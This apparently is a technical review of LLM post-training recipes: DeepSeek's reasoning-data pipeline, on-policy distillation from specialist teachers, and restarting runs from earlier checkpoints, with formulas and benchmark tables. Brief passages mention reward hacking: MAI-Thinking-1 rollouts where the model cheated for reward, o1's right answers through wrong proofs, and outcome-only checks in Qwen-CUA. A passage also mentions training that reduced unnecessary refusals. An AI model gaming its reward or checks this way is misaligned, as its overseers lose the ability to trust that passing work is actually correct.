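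In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who had worked on the open OLMo models, also doubted that starting with large-scale reinforcement learning is useful for models with 7 to 30 billion parameters. Lambert and Timbers describe R1-Zero as a way to seed the full model's reasoning, not a product in itself. For V3.2 and V4, DeepSeek later trained several specialist models and combined what they had learned.

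DeepSeek deliberately left reinforcement learning out of the distilled models' training and expected that adding it would improve them substantially. A student that only imitates depends on a teacher having found the solutions first. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the limits of human intelligence may require stronger base models and larger reinforcement learning runs.

### From o1 to GPT-5: what is known and what is guessed

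Before reasoning models appeared, there were good reasons to doubt that the loop could go far. In *Planning in LLMs*, a LessWrong forum discussion probably from late 2023, one participant expected a model to keep improving from its own corrected mistakes as long as recognizing a good output was easier than producing one. Another accepted that such gains were real but said that they "always top out quickly", after two or three iterations. This participant argued that a Go program keeps encountering new positions as it plays, whereas a language model that retrains on its own text gets no new information and eventually can no longer tell its better outputs from its worse ones. The participant allowed for some exceptions, such as theorem proving.

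Most published results of the time agreed. ReST-EM gained most in its first round, and the Llama 2 models that Havrilla and colleagues first trained on human solutions stopped improving after two rounds. DeepSeek passed rollouts to a new model only twice, so R1 does not disprove the claim about iterations. It shows how much a model can gain within a single long run when it has many questions and a reliable outside check.

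The pseudonymous writer Gwern was more optimistic about the loop. In a comment that Willison (2025) quoted on January 16, days before R1's release, Gwern argued that much of the point of o1 was to produce training data for the next model, o3. Once o1 had found a right answer, OpenAI could cut the dead ends from its reasoning and train o3 on the rest. o3 would then reach such answers more directly and could solve harder problems by searching longer.

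Gwern argued by analogy with board games. Letting a fixed program search longer helps at first, but the benefit soon shrinks, and a better network then helps more. A company might therefore earn more by using its best model to train a successor than by selling access to it. It could keep the large model private and release a cheaper one distilled from it.

Gwern was trying to work out what OpenAI's staff believed, and had no inside knowledge of how they had trained o3. The comment also included a warning that this kind of training might raise benchmark scores only once, with progress then continuing at its old pace, unless the gains carried over to very different tasks. Other participants asked where the feedback would come from outside mathematics and programming. One pointed out that o1 often reached right answers through wrong proofs, which would pass a check of the answer alone.

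DeepSeek's pipeline closely resembles Gwern's proposal. R1-Zero found correct answers using whatever method worked, and DeepSeek selected and cleaned up the rollouts, then trained a fresh model on them. This shows the method is practical, but it is not evidence that OpenAI used it to get from o1 to o3.

When GPT-5 launched in August 2025, OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck said the company had used o3 to generate training data for it. In an interview for Forward Future's *Inside GPT-5* around the same time, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, discussed why synthetic data was becoming essential.

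Bubeck confirmed that one OpenAI model generated training data for the next, but that could mean several things. o3 might have written explanations of difficult subjects, made up new problems, or solved existing ones so that OpenAI could select the correct solutions. Only the last is the loop that DeepSeek described. OpenAI has not published the amount of data, the selection method, or a comparison with a version of GPT-5 trained without the data, so o3's contribution to GPT-5's abilities can only be inferred.

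## Merging specialist models: DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra

DeepSeek-R1's reasoning samples all came from one line of models. For later models, DeepSeek trained a separate specialist for each kind of task, then combined their skills in one new model, the student. Xiaomi and Nvidia do this too. In the newest versions of this method, the student writes the rollouts itself, and the specialists only score each token.

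### Why developers train specialists

The simplest alternative is mixed reinforcement learning, where each batch contains mathematics, programming, web search and other tasks, each with its own reward. Improving one skill this way often makes another worse, a problem that Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) calls the see-saw effect. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a related problem. As Nvidia added domains, each one supplied fewer examples per batch, so the model learned less about each and the domains became harder to balance.

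The domains also need different training. A mathematics problem takes one answer and one check, while Nvidia's software repair tasks allow up to 200 turns before the hidden tests run. With separate specialists, each team can choose its own rewards and settings. If one run becomes unstable, the team restarts it while the others continue.

### DeepSeek-V3.2: fine-tuning, then mixed reinforcement learning

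For V3.2, released in December 2025, DeepSeek trained specialist models in six domains: mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agentic tasks, agentic coding and agentic search. (Agentic tasks require a series of actions with tools such as a search engine or a command line.) Each specialist started from the same base checkpoint and went through large-scale reinforcement learning. The specialists then generated training examples for the final model, much as an intermediate model had done for R1.

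Models fine-tuned on these examples scored slightly below the specialists. DeepSeek closed the gap with thousands of steps of mixed reinforcement learning. It combined reasoning, agentic tasks and human preferences in a single stage, because models trained in successive stages tend to forget what they learned in earlier ones.

This required about 85,000 agentic tasks, more than half of them web searches. For general agentic tasks, an automated agent built small artificial environments, such as a database of hotels and restaurants for planning a trip. It wrote a task, a solution and a program to check the solution, then made the task harder step by step. DeepSeek kept only tasks that V3.2 solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. This filter removes broken tasks, but also valid tasks that the model can't yet solve.

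### DeepSeek-V4: on-policy distillation

For V4, released in April 2026, DeepSeek entirely replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage with on-policy distillation from more than ten teachers. Each teacher had gone through fine-tuning and then GRPO in its own domain. DeepSeek also trained separate specialists for different levels of reasoning effort, using different length penalties.

*DeepSeek-V4* gives the objective as a weighted sum, which training makes as small as possible:

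L = Σ wᵢ · KL(π ‖ πᵢ), summed over the teachers i.

Here π is the student, πᵢ is a teacher and wᵢ is that teacher's weight. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(π ‖ πᵢ) = Σ π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / πᵢ(y|x)], summed over all possible rollouts y.

This is the reverse KL divergence, averaged over the student's text. Fine-tuning on a teacher's rollouts instead reduces the forward KL divergence, which is averaged over the teacher's text. On-policy distillation trains the student to continue from its own mistakes, which training only on the teacher's text does not do.

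DeepSeek wants the student to learn mathematics from the mathematics teacher and programming from the programming teacher, because a student trained to match several teachers on the same text can end up resembling none of them. The student that minimized the summed loss would give each next token a probability proportional to a weighted geometric mean of the teachers' probabilities. Suppose one teacher gives three words probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, another gives them 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80, and both have equal weight. The student would then give them about 0.36, 0.27 and 0.36.

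### A worked example with three words

Suppose that an agent has just changed a program, and that its vocabulary has only three words: "test", "edit" and "stop". The student gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the teacher gives them 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. At this position, the reverse KL divergence is

0.5 log(0.5/0.8) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.15) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.05) = −0.235 + 0.208 + 0.277 = 0.25.

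Training lowers this number by changing each word's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. When the calculation covers the whole vocabulary, the change to each logit is proportional to p · [log(q/p) + 0.25], where p is the student's probability for the word and q is the teacher's.

Another method takes less compute because it uses only the token the student wrote at each position. The log(q/p) for that token serves as its advantage in an ordinary reinforcement learning update. Each token therefore gets its own advantage, whereas GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same one.

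| | "test" | "edit" | "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's probability, p | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Teacher's probability, q | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| log(q/p) | +0.47 | −0.69 | −1.39 |
| Change to logits, whole vocabulary | +0.36 | −0.13 | −0.23 |
| Change if the student wrote "test" | +0.24 | −0.14 | −0.09 |
| Change if the student wrote "edit" | +0.35 | −0.49 | +0.14 |
| Change if the student wrote "stop" | +0.69 | +0.42 | −1.11 |

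The single-word updates equal the whole-vocabulary update when averaged over many draws, but any one of them can be far off. For example, if the student writes "stop", the update raises the logit of "edit", even though the teacher gives "edit" only half the probability that the student does.

DeepSeek uses the whole vocabulary because, it reports, single-token estimates make the gradient noisy and often make training unstable. With a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, a 10,000-token rollout has over a billion teacher probabilities. To avoid storing them, DeepSeek saves the output of the teacher's last layer for each token and recomputes the probabilities when it needs them.

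Other teams' tests do not show a general advantage for using more of the vocabulary. In preliminary experiments, Nvidia tried matching the teacher on its most probable tokens or on the whole vocabulary. Neither method improved results, and both did worse on some agentic benchmarks. But in *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026), matching several candidate tokens worked better for a model with 0.8 billion parameters that reads text in images. Its teachers had 4 billion parameters, and a student that small may need the extra information.

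With both methods, the student learns slowly when the teacher favors words the student rarely samples. If the student gives a word a probability of 0.001 and the teacher gives it 0.3, the single-token method produces a large update, but only about once in 1,000 draws. The whole-vocabulary method produces an update every time, but scales it by 0.001.

### How the ways of merging compare

*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of combining the same skills. The starting model was Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base after general fine-tuning, which the team trained into specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. A normalized score of 0 means no improvement over the starting model, and 1 means matching the specialists in their own domains.

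| Method | AIME 2025 | IFBench (instructions) | SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.4% | 42.7% | 35.8% | 0 |
| Specialist in each domain | 54.8% | 78.4% | 51.2% | 1 |
| Mixed reinforcement learning | 52.7% | 75.0% | 48.8% | 0.88 |
| Reinforcement learning, one domain after another | 48.5% | 77.1% | 47.8% | 0.78 |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' rollouts | 51.6% | 81.0% | 45.8% | 0.82 |
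| Averaging the specialists' parameters | 47.8% | 53.7% | 39.6% | 0.33 |
| Adding up the specialists' parameter changes | 49.4% | 78.2% | 48.8% | 0.86 |
| On-policy distillation | 51.5% | 77.9% | 50.4% | 0.94 |

On-policy distillation came closest to the specialists overall, but it only narrowly beat mixed reinforcement learning and scored lower than it on AIME 2025. None of the methods tested matched DeepSeek's approach for V3.2, which combined fine-tuning on the specialists' rollouts with mixed reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not show how much DeepSeek gained by changing its last stage.

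Distillation's clearest advantage was that it needed fewer rollouts. The distilled student roughly matched the specialists after about 25,000 rollouts on instructions and 30,000 on software, while mixed reinforcement learning needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each domain to come close. The teacher also adds little work per rollout, because it only has to process the student's text in one pass. It can do this while the student generates other rollouts, and Ma and colleagues measured almost no added time.

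These figures exclude the training of the specialist teachers. Ma and colleagues trained each specialist on 150,000 to 175,000 rollouts, about as many per domain as mixed reinforcement learning used. Together, specialist training and distillation needed more rollouts than the mixed run. However, the specialists can train in parallel, and a developer can redo the merge or replace one specialist without repeating the rest.

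### MiMo-V2-Flash and the choice of teacher

Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters, was an early large-scale example. Xiaomi used the single-token method and by default added the usual reward for a correct result:

advantage = log(q/p) + α · (advantage from the outcome reward),

where α sets the weight of the second term. This keeps a verifier in the last stage of training. With the teachers' probabilities alone, the student learns to imitate each teacher whether or not the teacher is right.

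After merging, the model scored 94.1% on AIME 2025, up from 89.3% and slightly above the mathematics teacher's 93.9%. On SWE-bench Verified it rose from 67.8% to 73.4%, compared with the teacher's 74.2%. It gained less on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, rising from 42.5% to 45.4% while the teacher scored 51.7%. In creative writing, where the starting model served as its own teacher, the score fell from 90.1% to 86.2%.

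The shortfall may arise because the BrowseComp teacher learned by supervised fine-tuning, while the mathematics and software teachers learned by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning mainly strengthens what a model already writes, so the student is likely to try what such a teacher prefers. But fine-tuning on other examples can teach a teacher behavior that the student rarely or never produces.

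Ma and colleagues tested a teacher from outside the student's line by replacing their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that was better at mathematics. At the start of training, the student's divergence from this teacher was about 0.19 per token, compared with 0.04 for the original specialist. With the single-token method, the student scored 45.6% on AIME 2025, about where it had started. When the student matched the teacher's 64 most probable tokens, training collapsed and the score fell to 0.9%. Both methods had worked about equally well with the original specialist. A good teacher for on-policy distillation therefore has to be close to the student as well as strong.

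### Nemotron 3 Ultra: distilling twice

Nvidia repeated the process for Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June 2026:

1. Nvidia fine-tuned the base model and trained it by mixed reinforcement learning. This gave the first student.
2. It trained specialists in areas such as software, office work, web search and safety.
3. The student wrote one rollout for each task and learned from the matching specialist's probabilities.
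4. Nvidia trained additional specialists starting from the improved student, then distilled again from these and the first specialists together.

| Test | Before | After iteration 1 | After iteration 2 | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 44.5 | 50.8 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| GDPval (office work) | 28.9 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 49.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.8 | 70.1 | 71.7 | 72.5 |
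| BrowseComp | 31.0 | 41.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 87.4 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 25.6 | 25.9 | 26.7 | 32.1 |
| OmniScience (avoiding made-up answers) | 46.3 | 77.9 | 78.7 | 87.0 |
| Average of all 11 tests | 57.8 | 65.9 | 67.1 | 69.8 |

The first iteration raised the average by 8.1 points, more than a third of which came from OmniScience alone. The second added 1.2 points, improving nine of the 11 scores, leaving GDPval unchanged and lowering LiveCodeBench by a point. It used both old and new specialists, so the gain reflects both further training from the old ones and the benefit of refreshing them. By then the student was within four points of the specialists on average, so it had less left to learn from them.

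Ma and colleagues also ran a second round, with new specialists in mathematics and instruction following but not software. The student's normalized score rose from 0.94 to 0.99. The new specialists scored 1.03, so training them from the merged student produced better teachers. The student closed about half of the gap between its earlier score and theirs.

Nvidia had the same problem with distant teachers. Different teams had trained the student and the specialists in parallel on different examples, and distilling the specialists directly into the student worked poorly. Nvidia therefore added a warm-up, a light round of fine-tuning on examples from the teacher's training data.

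| Test | Student | Distilled without warm-up | Distilled with warm-up | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 28.9 | 35.3 | 46.7 | 49.5 |
| BrowseComp | 31.0 | 33.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.6 | 26.3 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

Distillation closed 67% of the gap to the specialist on BrowseComp with the warm-up, but only 10% without it. For office work, the warm-up examples included rollouts from an unnamed stronger model, so a large part of the gain there came from imitating that model rather than from the student's own attempts.

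On Humanity's Last Exam, the warm-up made almost no difference. The reasoning specialist had learned from about 40 billion tokens of examples, mostly solutions written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Nvidia suggests that this gave the specialist abilities the student lacked, so its probabilities could rarely help with what the student wrote. Closing that gap may require training the student on the solutions themselves.

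### Skills that do not transfer

Most of these scores come from tests close to the training tasks. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also examined performance on tests further from the training data. They trained mathematics specialists from Qwen3-8B on three datasets of different difficulty, including GSM8K, and distilled the specialists into fresh copies of Qwen3-8B. They counted GSM8K and MATH-500 as close to the training data and three harder competition benchmarks as far from it.

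On the close benchmarks, students of a single specialist reached 97% of their teachers' scores. On the harder ones, they fell below the model they had started from:

| Training | Change from Qwen3-8B on the harder benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on one dataset (the specialists) | −11.4 points |
| Distillation from one specialist | −8.6 points |
| Mixed reinforcement learning on several datasets | −15.7 points |
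| Distillation from several specialists | −11.2 points |

Distillation lowered scores less than reinforcement learning did, but it still passed on much of the specialists' loss. Some loss was likely because of how the team sorted the benchmarks. A benchmark counted as close only if all three specialists kept more than 97% of the starting model's score on it, so the far group contained only benchmarks on which at least one specialist had got worse.

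A second experiment partly addresses this objection. Wang and colleagues used Qwen3-32B as the teacher, which was generally better than the student on the harder benchmarks too. The student still lost 3.0 points on them, so forgetting by the teacher does not fully explain the loss. Narrow training data was part of the cause. When the team replaced 10% of the GSM8K problems with more varied ones, the student beat its starting score on all five benchmarks.

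They also tested whether a student could combine skills it had learned from separate teachers. One student learned programming and the use of long documents, and improved at both. On programming questions about long documents, it scored 44%, the same as before training, while its two teachers scored 50% and 58%. Another learned programming and tool use, and its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 6.6% to 8.1%, while the teacher scored 9.8%. Mixed reinforcement learning also combined skills poorly. In a toy arithmetic task, however, it eventually overtook distillation at combining operations, perhaps because its reward depends on the right answer rather than an imperfect teacher.

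One remedy is to mix in unrelated tasks, with the starting model as the teacher. Adding programming tasks raised the GSM8K student's score on AIME 2025 from 60.8% to 67.5% and lowered its GSM8K score by 0.2 points. Nvidia does something similar in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), where the model's own starting checkpoint has a 10% share of one training mixture. The large developers also train on far more varied tasks than these experiments did, which should reduce the loss. The results come mainly from one 8-billion-parameter student, so they do not show how much of the loss remains in models like V4.

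### Merging without training

If the specialists share a base model, the final training stage may be unnecessary. In *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) merged two 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models by calculating the merged parameters directly. One model had been trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics and the other on programming.

Most of a language model's parameters are in linear layers, which multiply an input vector x by a matrix W. For each layer, the team looked for the matrix that best reproduces each specialist's output on that specialist's own inputs. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution:

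W = W₀ + (Σ ΔᵢGᵢ)(Σ Gᵢ)⁻¹, summed over the specialists i.

W₀ is the base model's matrix, Δᵢ is the change that specialist i's training made to it, and Gᵢ is the average of xxᵀ over that specialist's inputs, which measures how strong the inputs are in each direction. In the simplest case, if a direction is nine times as strong in the mathematics specialist's inputs as in the programming specialist's, the merged layer takes 90% of its change in that direction from the mathematics specialist. Adding the changes together would instead apply both in full.

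To measure the inputs, each specialist answered 256 problems and then processed its successful answers again. There were 175 successful answers for the mathematics specialist and 92 for the programming specialist. This took a few GPU-hours per specialist.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | HumanEval+ (programming) | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.4% | 10.0% | 45.7% | 31.6% |
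| Mathematics specialist | 91.8% | 43.3% | 71.3% | 59.8% |
| Programming specialist | 85.6% | 30.0% | 86.0% | 53.6% |
| Merged model | 90.8% | 38.3% | 84.1% | 61.1% |

Selecting the rollouts was essential because some of the mathematics specialist's answers repeated the same text until they reached the length limit. These answers were few but long enough to distort the measurements. When they were included, the method did no better on AIME 2025 than adding up the parameter changes.

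Yang and colleagues compared the merged model with the two specialists and with simpler parameter arithmetic, but not with a student trained by on-policy distillation. Two specialists are also much easier to reconcile than the ten or more behind V4, because specialists conflict wherever their inputs overlap. The method is still a useful baseline because a developer can run it in hours and then check whether distillation improves on it enough to justify the training.

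## Restarting from an earlier checkpoint: BFS-Prover-V2, MAI-Thinking-1 and Qwen-CUA

For its second iteration, Nvidia kept training the merged Nemotron 3 Ultra model. It could instead have gone back to an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's parameters, and trained that on the newest model's rollouts. Every project with more than one round faces this choice. Write θ₀ for the earlier checkpoint, θₖ for the model after round k, and Dₖ for the rollouts that the developer selects from it:

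- continuing: θₖ₊₁ = Train(θₖ, Dₖ)
- restarting: θₖ₊₁ = Train(θ₀, Dₖ)

After a restart, the new model learns from the old one only through Dₖ. It can pick up skills that appear in the selected rollouts without inheriting damage to the old parameters or habits that the selection removes. But it also loses any useful ability that the rollouts don't show, and it has to relearn in one go what the old model learned over k rounds.

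Goedel-Prover, STaR and Llama 3 restarted from an earlier checkpoint in every round, while ProofOptimizer and the preference training of Pang and colleagues continued from the previous round's model. Few of these projects tested the other approach.

### How much the rollouts carry over

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Model Can Help Itself*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own answers to mathematics questions, without checking whether the answers were right. They trained the model for two steps on each batch of answers, then used the updated model to generate the next batch. After 300 batches, they froze this model and used it to generate answers for training a student that started from the original parameters. They trained a third model on answers from the frozen original model instead. All three models were trained for the same number of steps.

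| Source of the training answers | MATH-500, one attempt | MATH-500, best of 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, as it improves | 65.0% | 87.6% |
| The trained model, frozen | 64.9% | 86.4% |
| The original model, frozen | 40.7% | 85.2% |

The answers alone gave the restarted student almost the whole gain in single-attempt accuracy. But the restart gained nothing, since it took a second run of the same length to reach a score the first model already had. The first model had not stalled, and it reached 67.8% when Li and colleagues trained it further. If rollouts carry over nearly everything, whether restarting is worthwhile depends on what the new model does not pick up from the old one.

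Restarting from an earlier checkpoint can also undo overfitting. *Beyond Human Data* restarted in every round to limit how far the model drifted from its base. This helped on HumanEval, a benchmark outside the training tasks.

Wolf and colleagues point to two other risks of continuing. A model may be unable to unlearn bad behavior from an earlier round, and its entropy may fall so low that later rounds have no variation to work with. They also tried a compromise that sets the new starting parameters to

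(1 − η) · (previous round's start) + η · (previous round's result).

Here η = 1 means continuing and η = 0 means restarting. Early over-optimization often persisted when training continued or started from a mixture, while restarting limited how far the model could improve. In that experiment, the restarted model received an updated reward model but no rollouts from its predecessor, so it had to find good replies from scratch each time. The three systems below avoid this by fine-tuning the restarted model before it explores again.

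### BFS-Prover-V2: retraining when progress stops

*Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL* (Xin, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes BFS-Prover-V2, the theorem prover that OptProver later adapted. BFS-Prover-V2 writes one tactic at a time and receives Lean's response before choosing the next. The team started from an earlier version of the prover and about 3 million formal statements, some from Goedel-Prover.

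In the inner loop, the current model runs about 10 million proof searches a round, or roughly three per statement. Each successful search gives pairs of a proof state and the tactic the model used there. According to Xin and colleagues, training on all these pairs soon brings diminishing returns, and the model settles into a few kinds of proof. They therefore filter individual steps as well as whole proofs.

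The filter uses the negative log-probability that the model gave to each tactic, which measures how surprising the tactic was. These values roughly follow a bell curve, and the team discards both ends:

- At the low end are obvious steps, such as a basic simplification. Training on them teaches the model little and makes it less likely to try anything else.
- At the high end are steps the model found very surprising. When the team looked at examples, many were poor choices that happened to work, such as a powerful tactic with a long list of unnecessary settings on a simple problem.

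The high end matters because fine-tuning reinforces unlikely tactics more strongly. If a tactic were a single token with probability p, training would push its logit up in proportion to 1 − p, so the push would be about a hundred times as strong for a tactic with a probability of 0.01 as for one with a probability of 0.99. Lean's check doesn't distinguish brilliant unusual steps from merely unusual ones, and the filter has the drawback of removing both.

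After each round, the team checks whether the benchmark score is still rising. If it is, they usually fine-tune the latest model for one pass over the new data and continue. If it has leveled off, they restart:

1. The best prover so far solves all the earlier problems again. It often finds shorter and more direct proofs than its predecessors did.
2. The team applies a much stricter version of the filter to the new proofs and discards all the old training data.
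3. They train a general pre-trained model on what remains, for three passes and with a peak learning rate four times as high as in an ordinary round.

They also retrain from the base model when a round yields a very large amount of new data.

The restarted model at first scores slightly lower than the one it replaces, but once back in the inner loop it soon passes the old peak. Xin and colleagues attribute this to a recovery of entropy. In their account, the old model had become very good at certain kinds of proof and had stopped trying others, while the new one explores more widely and finds proofs the old one would have missed. The scores fit this explanation, but Xin and colleagues give no measurements of the entropy recovery.

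The final 7-billion-parameter model solved 82.4% of the miniF2F test problems, compared with 73.0% for the first BFS-Prover, which was the same size. A 32-billion-parameter version solved 86.1% of miniF2F and 41.4% of ProofNet, a university-level benchmark. The miniF2F score rose to 95.1% when Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general Google model used only at test time, broke each theorem into smaller goals.

It is unclear how much of this came from restarting, because each retraining changed the starting parameters, the proofs, the strictness of the filter, the learning rate and the number of passes at once. The published curve follows a single line of models and includes no comparison in which the old model continued training on the same cleaned-up proofs.

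### MAI-Thinking-1: restarting to repair a run

In June 2026, Microsoft applied a similar method to a much larger model. *MAI-Thinking-1* describes a reasoning model that has about a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them for each token. The company wanted the model to learn its abilities without imitating other AI systems, so the team generated none of the 30 trillion tokens of pre-training text with language models and tried to remove AI-written pages from the web data. A second phase, called mid-training, added 3.55 trillion tokens with more science, mathematics and code.

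The mid-trained model had not been trained on any reasoning model's rollouts, so it had to develop long reasoning through reinforcement learning. This is a cleaner starting point than DeepSeek-R1's, whose base model was trained on many answers by OpenAI models. The exclusion applied only to pre-training. Language models later helped prepare the reinforcement learning tasks and judged some of the answers.

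Microsoft AI trained three specialist models separately with reinforcement learning: one for science, mathematics and competitive programming (STEM), one for software engineering and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. The STEM run was the longest. It started with a limit of 8,000 tokens per rollout, which the team doubled in stages to 128,000.

Early versions of this run sometimes collapsed. One program wrote the rollouts and another computed the training updates, and the two gave slightly different probabilities for the same token. This mismatch enters every GRPO update through the ratio ρ, and clipping does not always contain it. For instance, clipping sets no upper limit on ρ for tokens in a failed rollout, so a single token that seems to have become far more likely can produce a very large gradient. The team later capped ρ at 50 in all cases and brought the two programs' probabilities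 closer together.

Microsoft AI found that loading the last checkpoint from before a collapse often failed to rescue the run, because the parameters were already damaged many steps before the scores dropped. The team instead fine-tuned the mid-trained model on rollouts from the run and resumed reinforcement learning from there, a method it calls self-distillation. The rollouts are ordinary text, so they carry the reasoning without the numerical damage.

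The same procedure also let the team move the run onto a better pre-trained or mid-trained model when one became available, without losing the progress so far. This is impossible when training only continues from one set of parameters. The team could also change the format of the conversations or remove rollouts in which the model had cheated to get its reward. Restarts to repair a collapse became less frequent as the software improved.

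The team ran many experiments on which rollouts to pass on:

- About a million were enough for the restarted model to match the old one. Many more brought little benefit and risked narrowing the model's outputs, leaving less room to explore when reinforcement learning resumed.
- Rollouts from very early in the run did lasting harm, and the model needed many steps to recover.
- Rollouts from the final checkpoint alone gave weaker results after reinforcement learning resumed than a mixture from several late checkpoints. Microsoft AI suggests that the mixture is more varied.
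- For the same number of tokens, more problems helped more than extra rollouts per problem.
- Choosing rollouts at random beat choosing the shortest.
- A set that included rollouts with wrong final answers worked about as well as one with only correct rollouts. The team left out the wrong ones anyway, because it had far more correct ones than it needed.

The BFS-Prover-V2 recipe differs in some ways. It passes on proofs from only the best model so far and treats shortness as one of their merits. The two cases are hard to compare, since a Lean proof can be short because it uses a better tactic, while short written reasoning may just leave out the checking. *RLoop* (2025) also collects rollouts from several checkpoints within a run and fine-tunes the round's starting model on a selection of them.

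The finding about wrong answers is the most surprising, because other teams put so much work into selection. The mixed set still contained correct rollouts, and the failed ones probably showed the same habits of working and checking. If so, most of the benefit may come from which model wrote the rollouts, and little from the filter. The result from Li and colleagues also suggests this, since their student scored 24 points higher than the original model's student without any filter.

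Restarting has a drawback here too, because the new model could forget how to handle the long texts it had learned from in mid-training if the rollouts came from a stage with a low length limit. The team mixed some mid-training data back in to prevent this. It also used a high rate of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The dropout raised the restarted model's entropy and improved the reinforcement learning that followed.

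To combine the three specialists, Microsoft AI used the same procedure again, fine-tuning one model on rollouts from all of them for four passes:

| Area | Share of examples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| STEM and programming | 56% | 89% |
| Software engineering and tool use | 11% | 9% |
| Helpfulness and safety | 33% | 2% |

The STEM examples were more than twenty times as long as those for helpfulness and safety. The team found it important to balance the number of examples rather than the number of tokens. A short final run of reinforcement learning then improved safety and style and reduced unnecessary refusals. This run still included some STEM and programming problems, because without them the model slowly got worse at complex reasoning.

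The finished model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, 87.7% on LiveCodeBench and 73.5% on SWE-bench Verified. Microsoft AI gives exact scores for the finished model but shows the specialists' progress only as curves, so it is hard to tell how much merging them raised or lowered the scores. The evidence for restarting is also limited, because the team compared it with reloading a damaged run and not with continuing a healthy one, which would be a stronger baseline.

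### Restoring variety without a restart

Microsoft AI also controlled entropy during the run, which is less drastic than restarting. In its version of GRPO, an update stops reinforcing a token from a successful rollout once the token's probability reaches 2.5 times its original value. Whenever the entropy per token fell below 0.3, the team's program raised this limit in small steps, up to 5 times, so that rare tokens in successful rollouts could gain more probability. (An entropy of 0.3 is about that of a choice between one token at 91% and another at 9%.) When entropy was too high, the program lowered the limit again.

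*Long-MDR* (2026), on agents that research questions using text and images, restarts from a recent checkpoint, which Microsoft found unreliable. When entropy falls sharply while the reward is still below what the model could reach, the method reloads the latest checkpoint from before the fall and resumes with a lower learning rate and a larger entropy bonus. The two findings may be compatible. In Microsoft's case, numerical errors had built up long before anyone could see the collapse, whereas a drop in entropy is visible as it happens, so a recent checkpoint may still be sound.

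*Internalize the Temperature* (2026) keeps the collapsed model and trains it to imitate itself at a higher sampling temperature. At temperature T, each probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/T). With T = 1.5, a model that gives three tokens probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% would give them about 91%, 4% and 4%. After learning this flatter distribution, the model was about as accurate as before. On two small Qwen3 models, reinforcement learning after this step reached higher scores than continuing without it or raising the temperature only while generating rollouts. The larger projects lack this kind of comparison, though this one tests an alternative to restarting rather than restarting itself.

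### Qwen-CUA: new data for every restart

*Qwen-CUA* (2026), published in August by Alibaba's Qwen team and Xlang Lab, describes an agent that operates a computer from screenshots, using mouse and keyboard actions. The model has 397 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them for each token.

For the reinforcement learning, the team built about 40,000 tasks. Each has a written instruction, a starting state that the team can restore exactly, and a program that inspects the computer afterwards and gives a reward between 0 and 1. The program checks only the result, so any sequence of clicks that produces it will pass. Some tasks leave out necessary information, and the agent has to ask a simulated user for it. The team built long tasks in phases, checking the state at the end of each phase and using it as the starting point for the next.

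Each iteration begins with the failures of the latest model. Updated teacher models write new demonstrations for the tasks it cannot solve, people record themselves doing realistic work, and the team collects more data where the model is weakest. The recordings include work in specialist software such as Blender, a 3D graphics program. They capture only people's actions, so a language model adds the reasoning for each step.

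The team then fine-tunes a fresh model on the updated mixture, always starting from the same mid-training checkpoint, to pass on improvements through the data and avoid what it calls "inherited optimization drift". The team uses the old model mainly to find out what the next training set should contain, whereas in BFS-Prover-V2 and MAI-Thinking-1 the new model was trained on the old model's rollouts.

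Before reinforcement learning starts, the fine-tuned model attempts each candidate task eight times. The team keeps a task only if at least one attempt succeeds and at least one fails. For a task with success rate p, all eight attempts succeed with probability p⁸ and all eight fail with probability (1 − p)⁸, so the chance of keeping the task is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

During training, the model makes 16 valid attempts per task. The same formula with 16 in place of 8 gives the chance that a group has mixed results and so produces an update, if the reward is simply pass or fail:

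| Success rate p | Chance that the filter keeps the task | Chance that a group of 16 gives an update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8% | 15% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 56% |
| 0.2 | 83% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 99% | about 100% |
| 0.9 | 57% | 81% |
| 0.99 | 8% | 15% |

The filter treats very easy and very hard tasks alike. The model has almost nothing left to learn from a task with a success rate of 0.99, but a task at 0.05 could become one of the most useful in the set after the model improves somewhat. The filter still drops two out of three tasks at 0.05, and the model can't try those again until the next iteration.

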